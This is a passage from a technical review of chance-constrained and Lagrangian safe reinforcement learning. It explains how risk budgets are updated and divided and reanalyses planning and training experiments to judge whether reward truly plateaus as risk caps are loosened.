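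Ono and colleagues also ran a planner that takes a cap on failure probability directly, and set the cap at 1%. Over 100 random positions, its failure probability averaged 0.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points. The two planners modeled the vehicle somewhat differently, so their path costs are not comparable, but the difference in models can hardly explain why the risk was so much more predictable with one planner than with the other.

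The right penalty also varies from task to task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed penalties between 0.3 and 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The rule for each task was to choose the penalty with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return. This gave 0.3 for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and 10 for Ant, a four-legged one. In a task where a car drives to a goal, none of the eight satisfied the rule. Tessler and colleagues likewise found that a penalty that works in one domain can be disastrous in another. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues stress in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the success of Lagrangian methods depends crucially on the multiplier.

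Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue more broadly in *Position* that fixed penalties are often a poor fit for deep learning when a requirement is not negotiable. A penalty is still the better choice, as Ono, Williams and Blackmore concede, when the designer knows what a failure costs and has no particular limit in mind. If a lost delivery robot costs as much as 500 parcels earn, subtracting 500 parcels' worth of reward for each loss states the problem correctly, and the failure probability needs no separate limit.

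### Keeping a risk budget

A cap covers the whole episode, so what the agent may still risk depends on what has already happened. Suppose the cap is 0.6 and the agent takes an action that fails half the time. If it survives, let $r$ be its probability of failing later. Its total failure probability, seen from the start, is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot r.$$

This is at most 0.6 only if $r$ is at most 0.2. Brázdil and colleagues use this case to show why an agent must update its limit after every outcome. In general, if the budget is $\delta$ and the agent survives an action with failure probability $p$, its new budget is

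$$\delta' = \frac{\delta - p}{1 - p}.$$

Two simpler rules give wrong answers. An agent that kept the original limit of 0.6 after surviving could fail with a total probability of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, which exceeds the cap. An agent that just subtracted the 0.5 would have 0.1 left and could fail with a total probability of at most 0.55, which is below what the cap allows. Subtraction is too strict because the agent needs the remaining budget only if it survives, which happens half the time. For small risks the difference is slight. After an action with a 1% risk, a budget of 5% falls to 4.04%, compared with 4% by subtraction.

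In the ten-round game with a cap of 27.1%, the budget stays at 27.1% through the seven slow rounds, because they carry no risk. It then falls to 19.0%, 10.0% and finally zero as the agent survives the three fast rounds.

Under a limit on accumulated cost, the agent's remaining budget falls by the cost it has actually incurred, as in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. When failure is terminal, the agent incurs no cost until it fails, so its budget has to fall instead with the risks it has already survived.

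### Dividing the budget between outcomes

An action may have several safe outcomes, and the agent can plan to take more risk after some than after others. Let outcome $s'$ have probability $P(s')$ and budget $\delta_{s'}$. The plan satisfies the cap if

$$p + \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\delta_{s'} \le \delta.$$

Suppose a rover drives safely to a site that is equally likely to be rich or poor. Taking a sample has a 20% risk of failure at either site, and earns 10 on average at a rich site but only 1 at a poor one. Under an overall cap of 10%, the rover does best to sample at every rich site and no poor one. It then fails 10% of the time and earns 5 on average. If it had to keep the risk to 10% at each site, it could sample only half the time at either, and would earn 2.75 on average.

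The rover's budget is 20%, twice the original cap, after it reaches a rich site and zero after it reaches a poor one. In general, the best division gives each outcome a budget at which one more unit of risk would add about the same reward. This added reward per unit of risk is the multiplier, so the agent can use the same multiplier throughout the episode while its budget rises and falls.

Dividing a budget is hard in a large problem, because the right share for one outcome depends on the plans for all the others. Ayton and Williams avoid this with a stricter rule in their planner, Vulcan. For each complete history without a failure, Vulcan computes the probability $P$ that the actions in it would have caused one. With a fixed cap, it accepts a plan only if

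$$\frac{P}{1-P} \le \delta$$

for every such history that can occur. They prove that any plan that meets this condition also meets the cap. The planner can check each history separately, which makes the search much faster.

The rule also rejects some plans that satisfy the cap. In the ten-round game with a cap of 30%, three fast rounds give $0.271/0.729 = 0.372$, which is above 0.3, so Vulcan would reject them and play two. It would earn 11.42 instead of 11.88, about 4% less, which is in line with the average loss of a few percent that Ayton and Williams report for problems small enough to solve exactly. The loss can be much greater when the best plan gives different outcomes very different risk budgets. The rover could not sample even the rich site, because $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ is above its cap of 10%.

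### A linear program over a search tree

Brázdil and colleagues' algorithm, RAlph, combines a risk budget with a search. Its name joins "risk" to AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching ahead with learned predictions. Before each action, RAlph simulates possible futures from the current state and stores them as a tree, in which each node is a history of states and actions. The search stops at the leaves, where a learned predictor estimates how much reward is still to come and how likely the agent is to fail later.

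RAlph then solves a small linear program over this tree. Let $x_h$ be the probability of reaching history $h$, $R_h$ the discounted reward collected on the way, $n_h$ the number of steps, and $\hat v_h$ and $\hat r_h$ the predicted future reward and risk. The program is

$$\max_x \sum_{\text{leaves } h} x_h\,\big(R_h + \gamma^{n_h}\,\hat v_h\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\text{leaves } h} x_h\,\hat r_h \le \delta,$$

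together with flow conditions like those of the full program. The solution gives a probability for each action at the root. RAlph draws one, observes the outcome, updates the budget, discards the parts of the tree that no longer apply, and searches again. It can handle problems with millions of states because the program covers only the tree.

An example from their paper is small enough to solve by hand. The cap is 0.6 and the discount factor is 0.95. Action $a$ earns 1, then fails half the time and otherwise returns to the starting state. The predictor expects the agent to earn 1 more from there, with a risk of 0.4. Action $b$ earns nothing and leads to a state with a predicted risk of 0.1. If the agent plays $a$ with probability $q$, its expected reward is $1.475\,q$ and its risk is

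$$0.5\,q + 0.5\,q \times 0.4 + 0.1\,(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.6\,q.$$

The cap limits $q$ to at most 5/6, so the agent should play $a$ five times in six, which gives an expected reward of about 1.23.

An agent that draws $a$ and survives can then take the full predicted risk of 0.4, twice the budget of 0.2 calculated earlier, without breaking the cap on average. It can take more risk after drawing $a$ because the lottery might have given it the safer action $b$, which lowers the average. Updating the budget to 0.2 is stricter and keeps the agent within the cap even after the draw.

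Solving the linear program does not guarantee that RAlph stays within its risk budget. The predictions it uses may be wrong, and Brázdil and colleagues acknowledge that using them gives up formal guarantees. If no plan in the tree satisfies the budget, RAlph raises the budget to the lowest risk it can find in the tree and continues.

RAlph's way of updating the budget can also allow too much risk. When an outcome occurs, RAlph assumes that the agent would have taken the lowest achievable risk after each of the other outcomes, and gives the rest of the budget to the one that occurred. The rover could act with no risk at either site, so this rule would give it a budget of $0.10/0.5 = 20\%$ whichever site it reached. If it used the full budget at both, it would fail 20% of the time under a cap of 10%. In Brázdil and colleagues' experiments, however, the measured failure rate stayed within the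 cap.

### ConstrainedZero's adaptive threshold

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of search to agents that are unsure of their own state and act on a belief about it. From that belief, a neural network predicts the future reward, the probability of failure, and which actions look promising. The program trains the network on the results of its searches, then uses it to guide later ones.

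During a search, ConstrainedZero estimates the failure probability of each action it tries. If the action has an immediate risk $p$ and the predicted risk afterwards is $p'$, the total is

$$p + (1-p)\,p',$$

the same calculation as for the budget. An optional discount on the second term gives later failures less weight. The program averages these totals over repeated visits to get an estimate $F$ for each action. It then chooses among the actions whose estimate is below a threshold, favouring those that promise more reward or that it has tried less often.

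The obvious threshold is the cap itself. But early estimates are rough, and every action may appear to exceed a cap of 1%. ConstrainedZero therefore adapts the threshold $\Delta$ during the search. After each new estimate, it applies

$$\Delta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \Delta + \eta\,(1-\delta) & \text{if } F > \Delta,\\ \Delta - \eta\,\delta & \text{if } F \le \Delta,\end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. It then moves the result, if necessary, into the range between the lowest and highest estimates among the actions tried, so that at least one action always qualifies. The search uses this threshold or the original cap, whichever is higher, so adaptation can loosen the cap but never tighten it.

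With a cap of 1%, each step up is 99 times as large as a step down, so the steps balance out when about one estimate in a hundred exceeds the threshold. This controls how often the estimates exceed the threshold, which can differ from how often the agent fails. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold can cause deviations from the target. They also found that a larger step size loosened the threshold faster and raised both returns and failures.

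They tested the program on three simulated problems. In the first, a localisation task, the agent moves along a line without knowing its exact position and has to stop near the origin. Its readings are most accurate near a light ten units from the origin, and stopping in the wrong place counts as failure. In the second, an aircraft has to avoid a collision while keeping alerts and changes of direction to a minimum. In the third, an operator injects carbon dioxide underground and fails if any leaks. Each entry below gives the failure probability, followed by the average return over 100 episodes.

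| Version | Localisation (cap 0.01) | Aircraft (cap 0.01) | Carbon storage (cap 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ConstrainedZero | 0.01; 13.07 | 0.00; −0.74 | 0.05; 2.62 |
| Without adaptation | 0.66; 27.47 | 0.03; −1.00 | 0.69; 6.18 |
| Search without the trained network | 0.01; 1.86 | 0.32; 0.00 | 1.00; 6.87 |
| Trained policy without search | 0.01; 12.88 | 0.00; −0.86 | 0.06; 2.45 |

Without adaptation, the agent earned more than twice as much as the full program in the localisation task, but it failed 66% of the time. Only successful stops earn a reward in this task, so each success brought in about 81 on average, compared with about 13 for the full program. The full program's rewards were discounted more because it took time to find out where it was, while the agent without adaptation stopped early.

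A fixed threshold of 1% led to many more failures than the adaptive threshold, even though the adaptive one is never stricter. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed threshold ignores the outcomes of the agent's actions. A more specific cause may be the selection rule, which multiplies an action's score by zero if its estimated risk is above the threshold. If every action is above the threshold, they all score zero and the rule no longer separates safe actions from dangerous ones. The adaptive threshold prevents this by always letting through the action with the lowest estimated risk.

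Most of the benefit in these tests came from training. The trained policy did almost as well without search, whereas search without the network far exceeded the cap in two of the three problems. The learned failure estimate was also not enough by itself. In the localisation task, an agent that looked one step ahead and used only this estimate failed 80% of the time.

Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with its predecessor, BetaZero, which subtracts a penalty for failure from the reward. They varied the penalty from 10 to 1,000 in the localisation task. ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of return and safety than BetaZero did with any of these penalties, and it did not require a search for the right penalty.

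One failure in 100 episodes is weak evidence that the failure probability is within a 1% cap, since a true probability of 5% could produce the same result. ConstrainedZero also applies the original cap afresh in each search, without deducting the risk the agent has already taken, so its risk over a whole episode could exceed the cap even with perfect estimates.

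## What have planning experiments measured as the cap is loosened?

In 2020, Brázdil and colleagues published reward, realised risk and the spread between runs at several caps, so their results are easy to check. Their planner, RAlph, solves a small linear program over a tree of simulated futures. In the main experiment, it steered a robot through four grid mazes. The robot can move forward, turn left or turn right, and each step slightly reduces its reward. Some cells contain gold, which the robot can collect once, and others contain traps, which have a small chance of destroying it. In some mazes, a forward move can also push the robot sideways. The smallest maze has 20 states and the largest about 6.5 million, because each extra piece of gold doubles the number of states.

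RAlph was trained separately for each cap, with its predictions stored in a table, and then evaluated over 1,000 episodes. A cap of 1 puts no limit on the risk of failure.

| Maze | Cap | Average payoff (standard error) | Realised risk | Change from the cap above, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40.0 (0) | 0 | |
| 1 | 0.1 | 46.8 (0.8) | 0.094 | +8.3 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 52.4 (1.1) | 0.196 | +4.0 |
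| 2 | 0 | 61.0 (0) | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.1 | 65.8 (0.8) | 0.075 | +5.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 70.1 (1.0) | 0.136 | +3.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 281.2 (0.2) | 0 | |
| 3 | 0.1 | 281.7 (0.3) | 0.001 | +1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 280.0 (0.7) | 0.005 | −2.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1,270.0 (0) | 0 | |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1,311.1 (4.7) | 0.062 | +8.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 1,276.5 (4.1) | 0.110 | −5.5 |

The standard errors follow from the published standard deviations. If the payoffs of single runs have standard deviation $s$, the average of $n$ runs has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of

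$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}.$$

In Maze 4, the payoff fell by 34.7 when the cap was loosened from 0.1 to 1. The standard deviations at those caps are 149.57 and 130.61, so the standard error of the difference is 6.3 and the drop is 5.5 standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard errors only about one time in twenty.

These errors account only for chance variation in the evaluation runs. Training again at the same cap might have produced a different policy, and the published table has only one result for each setting.

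### From rising reward to a plateau

In Maze 1, the payoff clearly rose both times the cap was loosened. With a cap of zero, every run earned 40. With a cap of 0.25, every run that survived earned 70. With a cap of 0.1, the survivors averaged 53.70 with a standard deviation of 14.95, almost exactly the spread that a mixture of 40s and 70s with that average would have. The robot therefore seems to have chosen at random between a safe plan and a risky one, taking the risky one in about 51% of runs. This matches the best mix the cap allows, since the risky plan failed 19.6% of the time and $0.1/0.196$ is 0.51.

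The robot's measured failure rate was 0.196, below the cap of 0.25. The gap is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the policy was optimal, reward had already levelled off at a failure probability of about 20%. Brázdil and colleagues tried no looser cap in this maze, so their results cannot confirm this.

In Maze 2, reward appears to flatten when plotted against the cap but not when plotted against realised risk, so it helps to plot both. Raising the cap from 0.1 to 1 added only 4.4 to the payoff, but it also raised realised risk only from 0.075 to 0.136. The payoff rose by about 71 per unit of realised risk over this step and about 63 over the previous one, a difference well within the noise. The results are consistent with a straight line of payoff against realised risk that ends abruptly near 0.136.

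RAlph was probably a little below the reward curve at the cap of 0.1. A lottery between the safe policy and the uncapped one could use the whole cap and earn about 67.7, compared with RAlph's measured 65.8. The shortfall is 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance. But RAlph's realised risk was only 0.075, and it earned almost what the lottery would earn at that risk, which suggests it fell short because it didn't use all the risk allowed.

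In Maze 3, raising the cap above zero made almost no practical difference to the payoff. The largest difference, between caps of 0.1 and 1, is 2.4 standard errors, so it may not be noise, but it is only 0.6% of the payoff. About two thirds of it comes from five failures in 1,000 runs instead of one, which could easily be chance. Search effort mattered at least as much as the cap. When Brázdil and colleagues halved the number of simulated futures per decision at a cap of 0.1, the payoff fell to 279.3, lower than at any of the three caps with the full search.

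One entry for this maze must also be wrong. At a cap of 0.1, the table gives the survivors' average as 281.169, the same as at a cap of zero. If that were right, the single failed run would have had to earn about 835 to bring the overall average to 281.723.

### Why the robot earned less with no cap

In Maze 4, the payoff rose to 1,311 when the cap on the risk of failure went from 0 to 0.1, then fell when the robot could take any risk. Loosening the cap cannot lower the best achievable reward, because every policy allowed under the tighter cap is still allowed. The uncapped policy was therefore suboptimal. It earned only 1.6 standard errors more than the policy that never failed.

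Reward fell without a cap because the robot collected less in the runs it survived, averaging 1,307 compared with 1,350 under a cap of 0.1. It also failed in 110 runs instead of 62, but these extra failures don't account for the fall, since it had usually collected more before failing.

Brázdil and colleagues suggest that a tight cap can help by narrowing the search. A planner that avoids risk explores less of the maze, so it may find a good policy sooner if the risky paths are poor. Their counts of search nodes fit this explanation in Maze 3, where RAlph created 8 million nodes with a cap of 0 and 43 million without a cap, but not in the other mazes. In Maze 4, RAlph created 108 million nodes with a cap of 0, 123 million with a cap of 0.1, and only 54 million without a cap.

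Too little search is therefore at least as plausible an explanation for Maze 4. The uncapped version trained for 26 seconds, compared with 821 seconds at the cap of 0.1. This overstates the difference in search, because RAlph skips the linear program when the cap is 1 and so spends less time on each decision. Without the linear program, RAlph also chooses actions differently, by how often the search visited them. The last row for each of Mazes 2 to 4 therefore comes from a different decision rule as well as a looser cap.

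A weak search can exaggerate how much reward an agent gains from a looser cap. The same study tested RAMCP, a weaker planner from the earlier paper by Chatterjee and colleagues, which Brázdil and colleagues adapted to failure states. RAMCP has no training phase and has to search afresh in every episode. In Maze 1, it earned 12.8, 30.8 and 45.1 at caps of 0, 0.1 and 0.25. Raising the cap from 0 to 0.25 therefore increased its reward by 32 units, compared with 12 for RAlph. Much of RAMCP's apparent gain from risk came from its poor planning when no risk was allowed.

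In Maze 3, RAMCP failed in 65% of runs with a cap of 0, 65% with a cap of 0.1, and 91% with no cap. Its payoffs were 92.5, 93.2 and 21.7, respectively. Loosening the cap could not have helped an agent that was already exceeding it. With five times as many simulations per decision at the cap of 0.1, RAMCP's payoff rose to 161.8 and its failure rate fell to 41%.

### An earlier sweep over risk bounds

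Chatterjee and colleagues tested RAMCP over a range of risk bounds in 2018. They used the two mazes from their comparison of deterministic and randomised policies, and a third in which the robot knew its exact position. Risk again meant the chance of a low payoff, not of destruction. They started with no bound, then set increasingly tight ones until the planner could no longer find a policy that met the bound. They averaged the results of 1,000 runs at each setting.

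The average payoff tended to fall as the bound tightened, as the theory predicts, but at some points it rose. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the short time limit on each decision. The planner spent much of that time calculating exactly where the robot might be, and in the larger mazes it could not explore enough to get close to the best policy.

The design also limits what the sweep can show about a plateau. The bounds started near the planner's unconstrained risk, so nearly all of them should have been binding. At the tightest bounds, RAMCP may fail to find an acceptable policy even if one exists. When it cannot guarantee the bound, it minimises risk instead of maximising payoff, so points near that end may come from a different objective.

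### A warehouse and a satellite

Recent experiments test more caps. In *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, a warehouse robot can drive through an area where people are picking goods or go round it by the outer aisles. Contact with a person or another moving obstacle ends the task. The robot is not given in advance the penalty for crossing each part of the floor, and one move in ten slips sideways.

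The learner plans each route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast method for finding shortest paths. To take account of risk, it adds the following term to the cost of each step, where $\hat p$ is the estimated chance of contact:

$$-\lambda \log(1-\hat p).$$

Survival probabilities multiply along a route, so their logarithms add, as a shortest-path algorithm requires. As in other primal-dual methods, the learner adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each episode, so it keeps to the cap on average, but a single route may exceed it.

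Without a cap, the robot's contact rate was 0.307, just above the loosest cap in the sweep. As the cap tightened from 0.30 to 0.02, the realised rate fell from 0.268 to 0.011, while the cost rose by 52%, from 22.41 to 33.99. On average, each additional percentage point of realised risk lowered the cost by 0.45 units. Permitting more risk keeps lowering the cost over almost the entire range, because the shorter route goes through the area with people in it.

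A satellite inspection task gave nearly the opposite result. Carer and Abdin (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a spacecraft to photograph a navigation satellite from a series of viewpoints. The spacecraft earns reward for each part of the satellite's surface it sees for the first time and must not enter a sphere around the satellite. Errors in navigation and thrust make every transfer between viewpoints uncertain. In one example, a transfer planned to graze the edge of the sphere had a 62% chance of entering it.

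Carer and Abdin varied the risk budget from 0.01 to 0.20, and the realised violation rate never exceeded the budget. The tightest budget required no extra fuel. Under a budget of 0.02, the spacecraft saw 98.7% of the satellite's surface with a violation rate of 0.47%. Since coverage cannot exceed 100%, no looser budget could have added more than 1.3 percentage points. The curve is therefore almost flat beyond that budget, which can rarely be shown without finding the best policy. This is probably because safe viewpoints show almost as much of the satellite as risky ones.

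The budget in this study limits the average share of transfers that enter the sphere, not the chance of entering it at least once during the inspection. If breaches were independent, a rate of 0.47% per transfer would give a 4.6% chance of at least one breach in ten transfers. The caps in the warehouse and satellite studies are therefore not directly comparable.

The satellite study also compared its method with the usual practice of enlarging the forbidden sphere by a fixed margin and then planning as if there were no errors. At similar coverage, the policy with the risk budget had less than half the violation rate.

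### When failing saves money

Average energy use can be misleading when failure ends a run early, because a failed run stops using energy. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulated a delivery robot that must reach a target within 15 steps without entering a forbidden region. Moving uses energy, and not arriving counts as a failure. The standard capped problem minimises the average energy used over all runs. Its solution sends some robots by a long, safe route and leaves the others near the start, because staying put uses almost no energy.

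On a map with a narrow shortcut through the forbidden region, the robot had to succeed at least 60% of the time. Under the standard formulation, failed runs cost 0.68 on average and successful ones 16.23. Allowing more failures lowered the average cost over all runs linearly, but only because the robot gave up on more runs. The average cost of successful runs did not fall. Reward, measured as negative cost, would keep rising until the cap reached 100%, when the best policy would be never to leave.

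To remove this incentive, Schmid and colleagues propose minimising the cost of safe runs only. With the same success requirement, the average cost was then 14.31 for successful runs and 6.75 for failed ones, because the robots that failed had been trying to use the shortcut. The average over all runs rose from 9.46 to 11.39, so the usual measure would rank the new policy as worse, although its successful runs had a lower average cost than the old policy's.

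They also varied the weight on safety in the new formulation, rather than a cap on risk. This gave four levels of realised risk, each measured over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Weight on safety | Failure probability | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 16.99 |
| 18 | 0.36 | 14.61 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 12.63 |
| 14 | 0.54 | 12.41 |

Here more risk does lower the cost of deliveries, and the reduction does not shrink as risk rises. Each extra percentage point of failure lowered the cost by about 0.07 units between 4% and 36%, and by about 0.12 between 36% and 53%. This does not contradict the rule that the reward curve never gets steeper, because that rule applies to averages over all runs. An average over successful runs gives more weight to the safer policy in a lottery, since more of its runs succeed. For example, a lottery between the policies in the first and last rows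 that failed 36% of the time would have an average successful cost of 14.88, compared with 14.06 on a straight line between the two rows.

The same caution applies to the payoffs from maze runs that the robot survived. They help explain what the robot did, but the reward curve should show only the average over all runs.

### How much of the permitted risk do agents use?

RAlph's realised risk was below every nonzero cap in the four mazes. In the warehouse, the robot used 89% of the loosest cap but 55% of the tightest. Realised risk can be below the cap because the cap is slack, the agent has no plan that uses the remainder, or the algorithm is too cautious. A result at a looser cap can help to show which explanation applies. In Maze 2, the robot earned more without a cap, so the best randomised policy at a cap of 0.1 must have used all of it, and RAlph's realised risk of 0.075 was too low.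 In Maze 4, RAlph's realised risk was 0.062 at the same cap, but the uncapped policy was too poor to show whether more risk was worth taking.

In Maze 1, the realised risk of 0.094 under a cap of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.009, so the policy's true failure probability could be slightly above the cap.

*Threshold UCT* (2024) measured how often planners stayed within their caps across many similar mazes, with 300 runs for each combination of maze and settings. It compared its own planner, T-UCT, with RAMCP and CC-POMCP. T-UCT estimates the whole trade-off between reward and cost at each point in the search, while CC-POMCP penalizes cost and adjusts the penalty as it searches. Some mazes had 25 by 25 cells and 50 pieces of gold, giving about $10^{17}$ states.

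With a cap of zero, all three planners met the cap about equally often. With looser caps, RAMCP met it less often, and in the large mazes it succeeded in at most half of the cases, while T-UCT succeeded in 80% to 100%. RAMCP did worse with looser caps because it could usually detect whether a plan had any risk, which is all a cap of zero requires, but was poor at estimating how much.

CC-POMCP had the opposite fault, often keeping to the cap by doing very little. In a simulation of maintenance jobs in Manhattan, the agent earned a reward of 1 for each job it reached and incurred a cost of 0.1 if it arrived late. CC-POMCP turned down almost every job, partly because the weight it put on cost adjusted too slowly. T-UCT earned up to ten times as much. Raising the cap for a planner this cautious may add almost no reward, even when a better planner could use the extra risk.

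## How can a true plateau be told from a fault of training?

When the policy is a neural network, researchers have only the results of training, and training may miss the best policy that a risk limit allows. They usually train a new agent at each of several limits. If reward levels off as the limit rises, either no policy can earn more or the algorithm has failed to find one that does.

Most of these experiments limit the expected total cost, not the probability of failure. In Safety Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks, each step in which a robot touches an obstacle or breaks a speed limit typically adds 1 to the cost, and the episode continues. A common limit is 25 per episode, which allows an average of 25 such steps, not a 25% chance of failure.

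The theory of the reward curve and its multiplier still applies, because it only requires reward and cost to be averages over episodes. But it describes only the best policies. The curve $v(d)$ is the best return possible under a cost limit $d$. Apart from measurement noise, a trained agent's return lies on or below this curve, so a sweep over cost limits can produce a line that falls, bends upwards or flattens too soon.

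The shape of the curve helps to expose such faults. Suppose two trained policies have average costs $d_1 < d_2$ and returns $R_1$ and $R_2$. A lottery between them can reach any point on the line that joins them, so for a limit $d$ between the two costs,

$$v(d) \;\ge\; R_1 + \frac{d-d_1}{d_2-d_1}\,(R_2-R_1).$$

If an agent trained at limit $d$ earns clearly less than this, training has fallen short, and we can tell without knowing the true curve.

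### A slack limit and a large loss

In an early example from 2018, Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO, their algorithm that learns a penalty weight along with the policy, on six simulated robots. They limited average torque to 25% to spare the motors. For comparison, they trained agents with no penalty on torque and with several fixed penalties. The table shows results for the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper.

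| Robot | Training | Average torque | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | No penalty | 24.6% | 3,364 |
| Walker2d | Fixed penalty of 0.1 | 13.6% | 824 |
| Walker2d | RCPO, limit 25% | 25.2% | 592 |
| Hopper | No penalty | 31.5% | 2,611 |
| Hopper | Fixed penalty of 0.1 | 15.7% | 866 |
| Hopper | RCPO, limit 25% | 26.0% | 1,139 |

On Walker2d, an agent trained without a penalty stayed within the torque limit and earned a reward of 3,364, so the best reward possible under the limit is at least that high. RCPO earned less than a fifth of that while using slightly more torque. The limit was not holding reward down, so the loss came from training.

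The margin is narrow, and the published table doesn't include the spread between runs. But if the unpenalised policy really used 26% torque, randomly choosing it 92% of the time and the fixed-penalty policy the other 8% of the time would meet the limit and still earn a reward of about 3,160.

Tessler and colleagues give no specific reason for this result, but they warn that a large penalty early in training can make an agent attend only to the constraint and settle into poor behaviour. Something similar may have happened here if the robot used more torque while it was still learning to walk, since RCPO would then have raised the penalty.

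For Hopper, "Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" does not establish whether RCPO or the fixed penalty was better. Choosing at random between the unpenalised policy, in 59% of episodes, and the penalised one, in the rest, would beat both, averaging 25% torque and earning about 1,890. The torque limit did restrict reward here, but RCPO still earned much less than the limit allowed.

### Sweeps over cost limits

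Some sweeps have the shape that theory predicts. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian at cost limits of 15, 25 and 35 on a new set of robot tasks. PPO is a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and the Lagrangian version adds a penalty on cost with a learned weight. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it.

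A limit that is reasonable in one task can be very tight in another. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, first used limits suited to each of six Safety Gymnasium tasks, then set the same limit of 20 for all six. The results below are for PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs.

| Task | Limit | Realised cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
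| Push | 20 | 19.82 | 1.81 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 4.77 |
| Button | 20 | 18.50 | 2.62 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 8.96 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 3,057 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 19.54 | 3,075 |

Li and colleagues overstate how much a tight limit restricts Push, a task in which a robot moves a box to a target past fixed obstacles. They describe the returns in Push and Button at a limit of 20 as near zero, and argue that tight limits make complex tasks infeasible. But a robot that stands still should earn about 0 and hit nothing, so using the policy trained at a limit of 35 in a random 55% of episodes, and standing still in the rest, would give an average cost of 20 and a return of about 2.6. That is over 40% more than the 1.81 that training at a limit of 20 achieved. The limit does lower the return, but the algorithm seems to have lowered it further. Some of the gap could be chance, since no spread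 was published for the limit of 20.

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two algorithms, CPO and CUP, at training four simulated hands to play a piano piece. Drawing too much power incurred a cost, which was limited to 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 or 144, with three training runs at each limit. CPO keeps each update within an estimate of the limit, and when the agent is over the limit, it works only on reducing cost. It earned less reward and played less accurately at the two strict limits than at the two loose ones. CUP pulls each update back towards policies that it estimates to be within the limit, and its final accuracy was lowest at the loosest limit.

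The best achievable reward cannot fall as a limit loosens, but accuracy might, because the reward that the agents were maximising also counted how close the fingertips were to the right keys. In another test in the same benchmark, noisy observations cut accuracy from about 0.29 to 0.15 while reward hardly changed. CUP's low accuracy at the loosest limit therefore gives reason to suspect a fault of training but does not prove one. With only three runs per limit, it could also be chance.

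Both algorithms finished above the strictest limit, 4.32, so their results there are weak evidence of the best reward possible within it. Xu and colleagues suggest that strict limits make accurate playing harder to learn. If so, CPO may have earned less reward at the strict limits partly because 5 million steps were too few to finish training. More training at those limits would then raise the reward and make the curve flatter.

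In another sweep, the same budgets gave very different returns depending on how the agent chose its actions. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, began with an agent that adapts to a new task from its recent history, without further training. The agent receives a cost budget as an input. They then added a filter, or shield, that compares the predicted future cost of each possible action with the remaining budget $B$. If the predicted cost $\hat Q$ is higher, the shield multiplies the action's weight by

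$$e^{-(\hat Q - B)}.$$

They tested both versions over a range of budgets in five environments. The changes below are averages over the budgets.

| Environment | Change in return with the shield | Change in cost with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| Point robot | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car robot | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% |
| HalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |

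In the first four environments, the shielded agent earned more at no higher average cost, so the original agent was well below the reward curve. The clearest case is the dark room, where the agent cannot see the goal or the obstacles and has to find them by trial. With a budget near 1, the original agent's total return stayed under 10, while the shielded agent earned over 40 and kept to the budget. Someone who had tested only the original agent could have blamed the low return on the tight budget.

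### Causes of a false plateau

An agent that explores too little may never find the actions that make extra risk worthwhile. A strict limit makes this more likely. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, prove this for CPO with a small example. The agent earns its reward by entering a second state, where one action is safe and the other has a cost. The best policy always enters and then acts safely. At first, though, the agent sometimes takes the costly action, so entering has an expected cost. Under a limit of zero, CPO never raises the probability of entering. An agent that starts with a 50% chance of entering can therefore never earn more than half the best reward.

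The same problem appeared in their experiments. In a task where a car drives in circles, with a cost limit of zero, CPO earned a reward of 0.96 at an average cost of 0.98. Their own algorithm requires each update to achieve only part of the available cost reduction and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. It earned 7.5 at a cost of 0.28, so CPO's low reward was clearly not necessary for safety.

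The multiplier may also oscillate or get stuck. When it keeps swinging around its correct value, as in the ten-round game, the result depends on when training stops. When the cost limit is zero, the multiplier can never decrease, because the cost is never below the limit. Wagner and colleagues note that this makes the outcome very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. Early mistakes can also leave the multiplier far too high for the rest of training.

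Cautious risk estimates leave part of the allowance unused. Suppose a planner for the ten-round game adds up the risks of the rounds, counting 10% for each fast one. It counts six fast rounds as 60%, although the agent fails only 46.9% of the time, because it cannot fail in a later round if it has already failed. Under a cap of 47%, the planner allows four fast rounds. The agent then fails 34.4% of the time and earns 12.19 instead of 12.43. Its reward stays at 12.19 until the cap reaches 50%, and reaches its maximum only at 60%.

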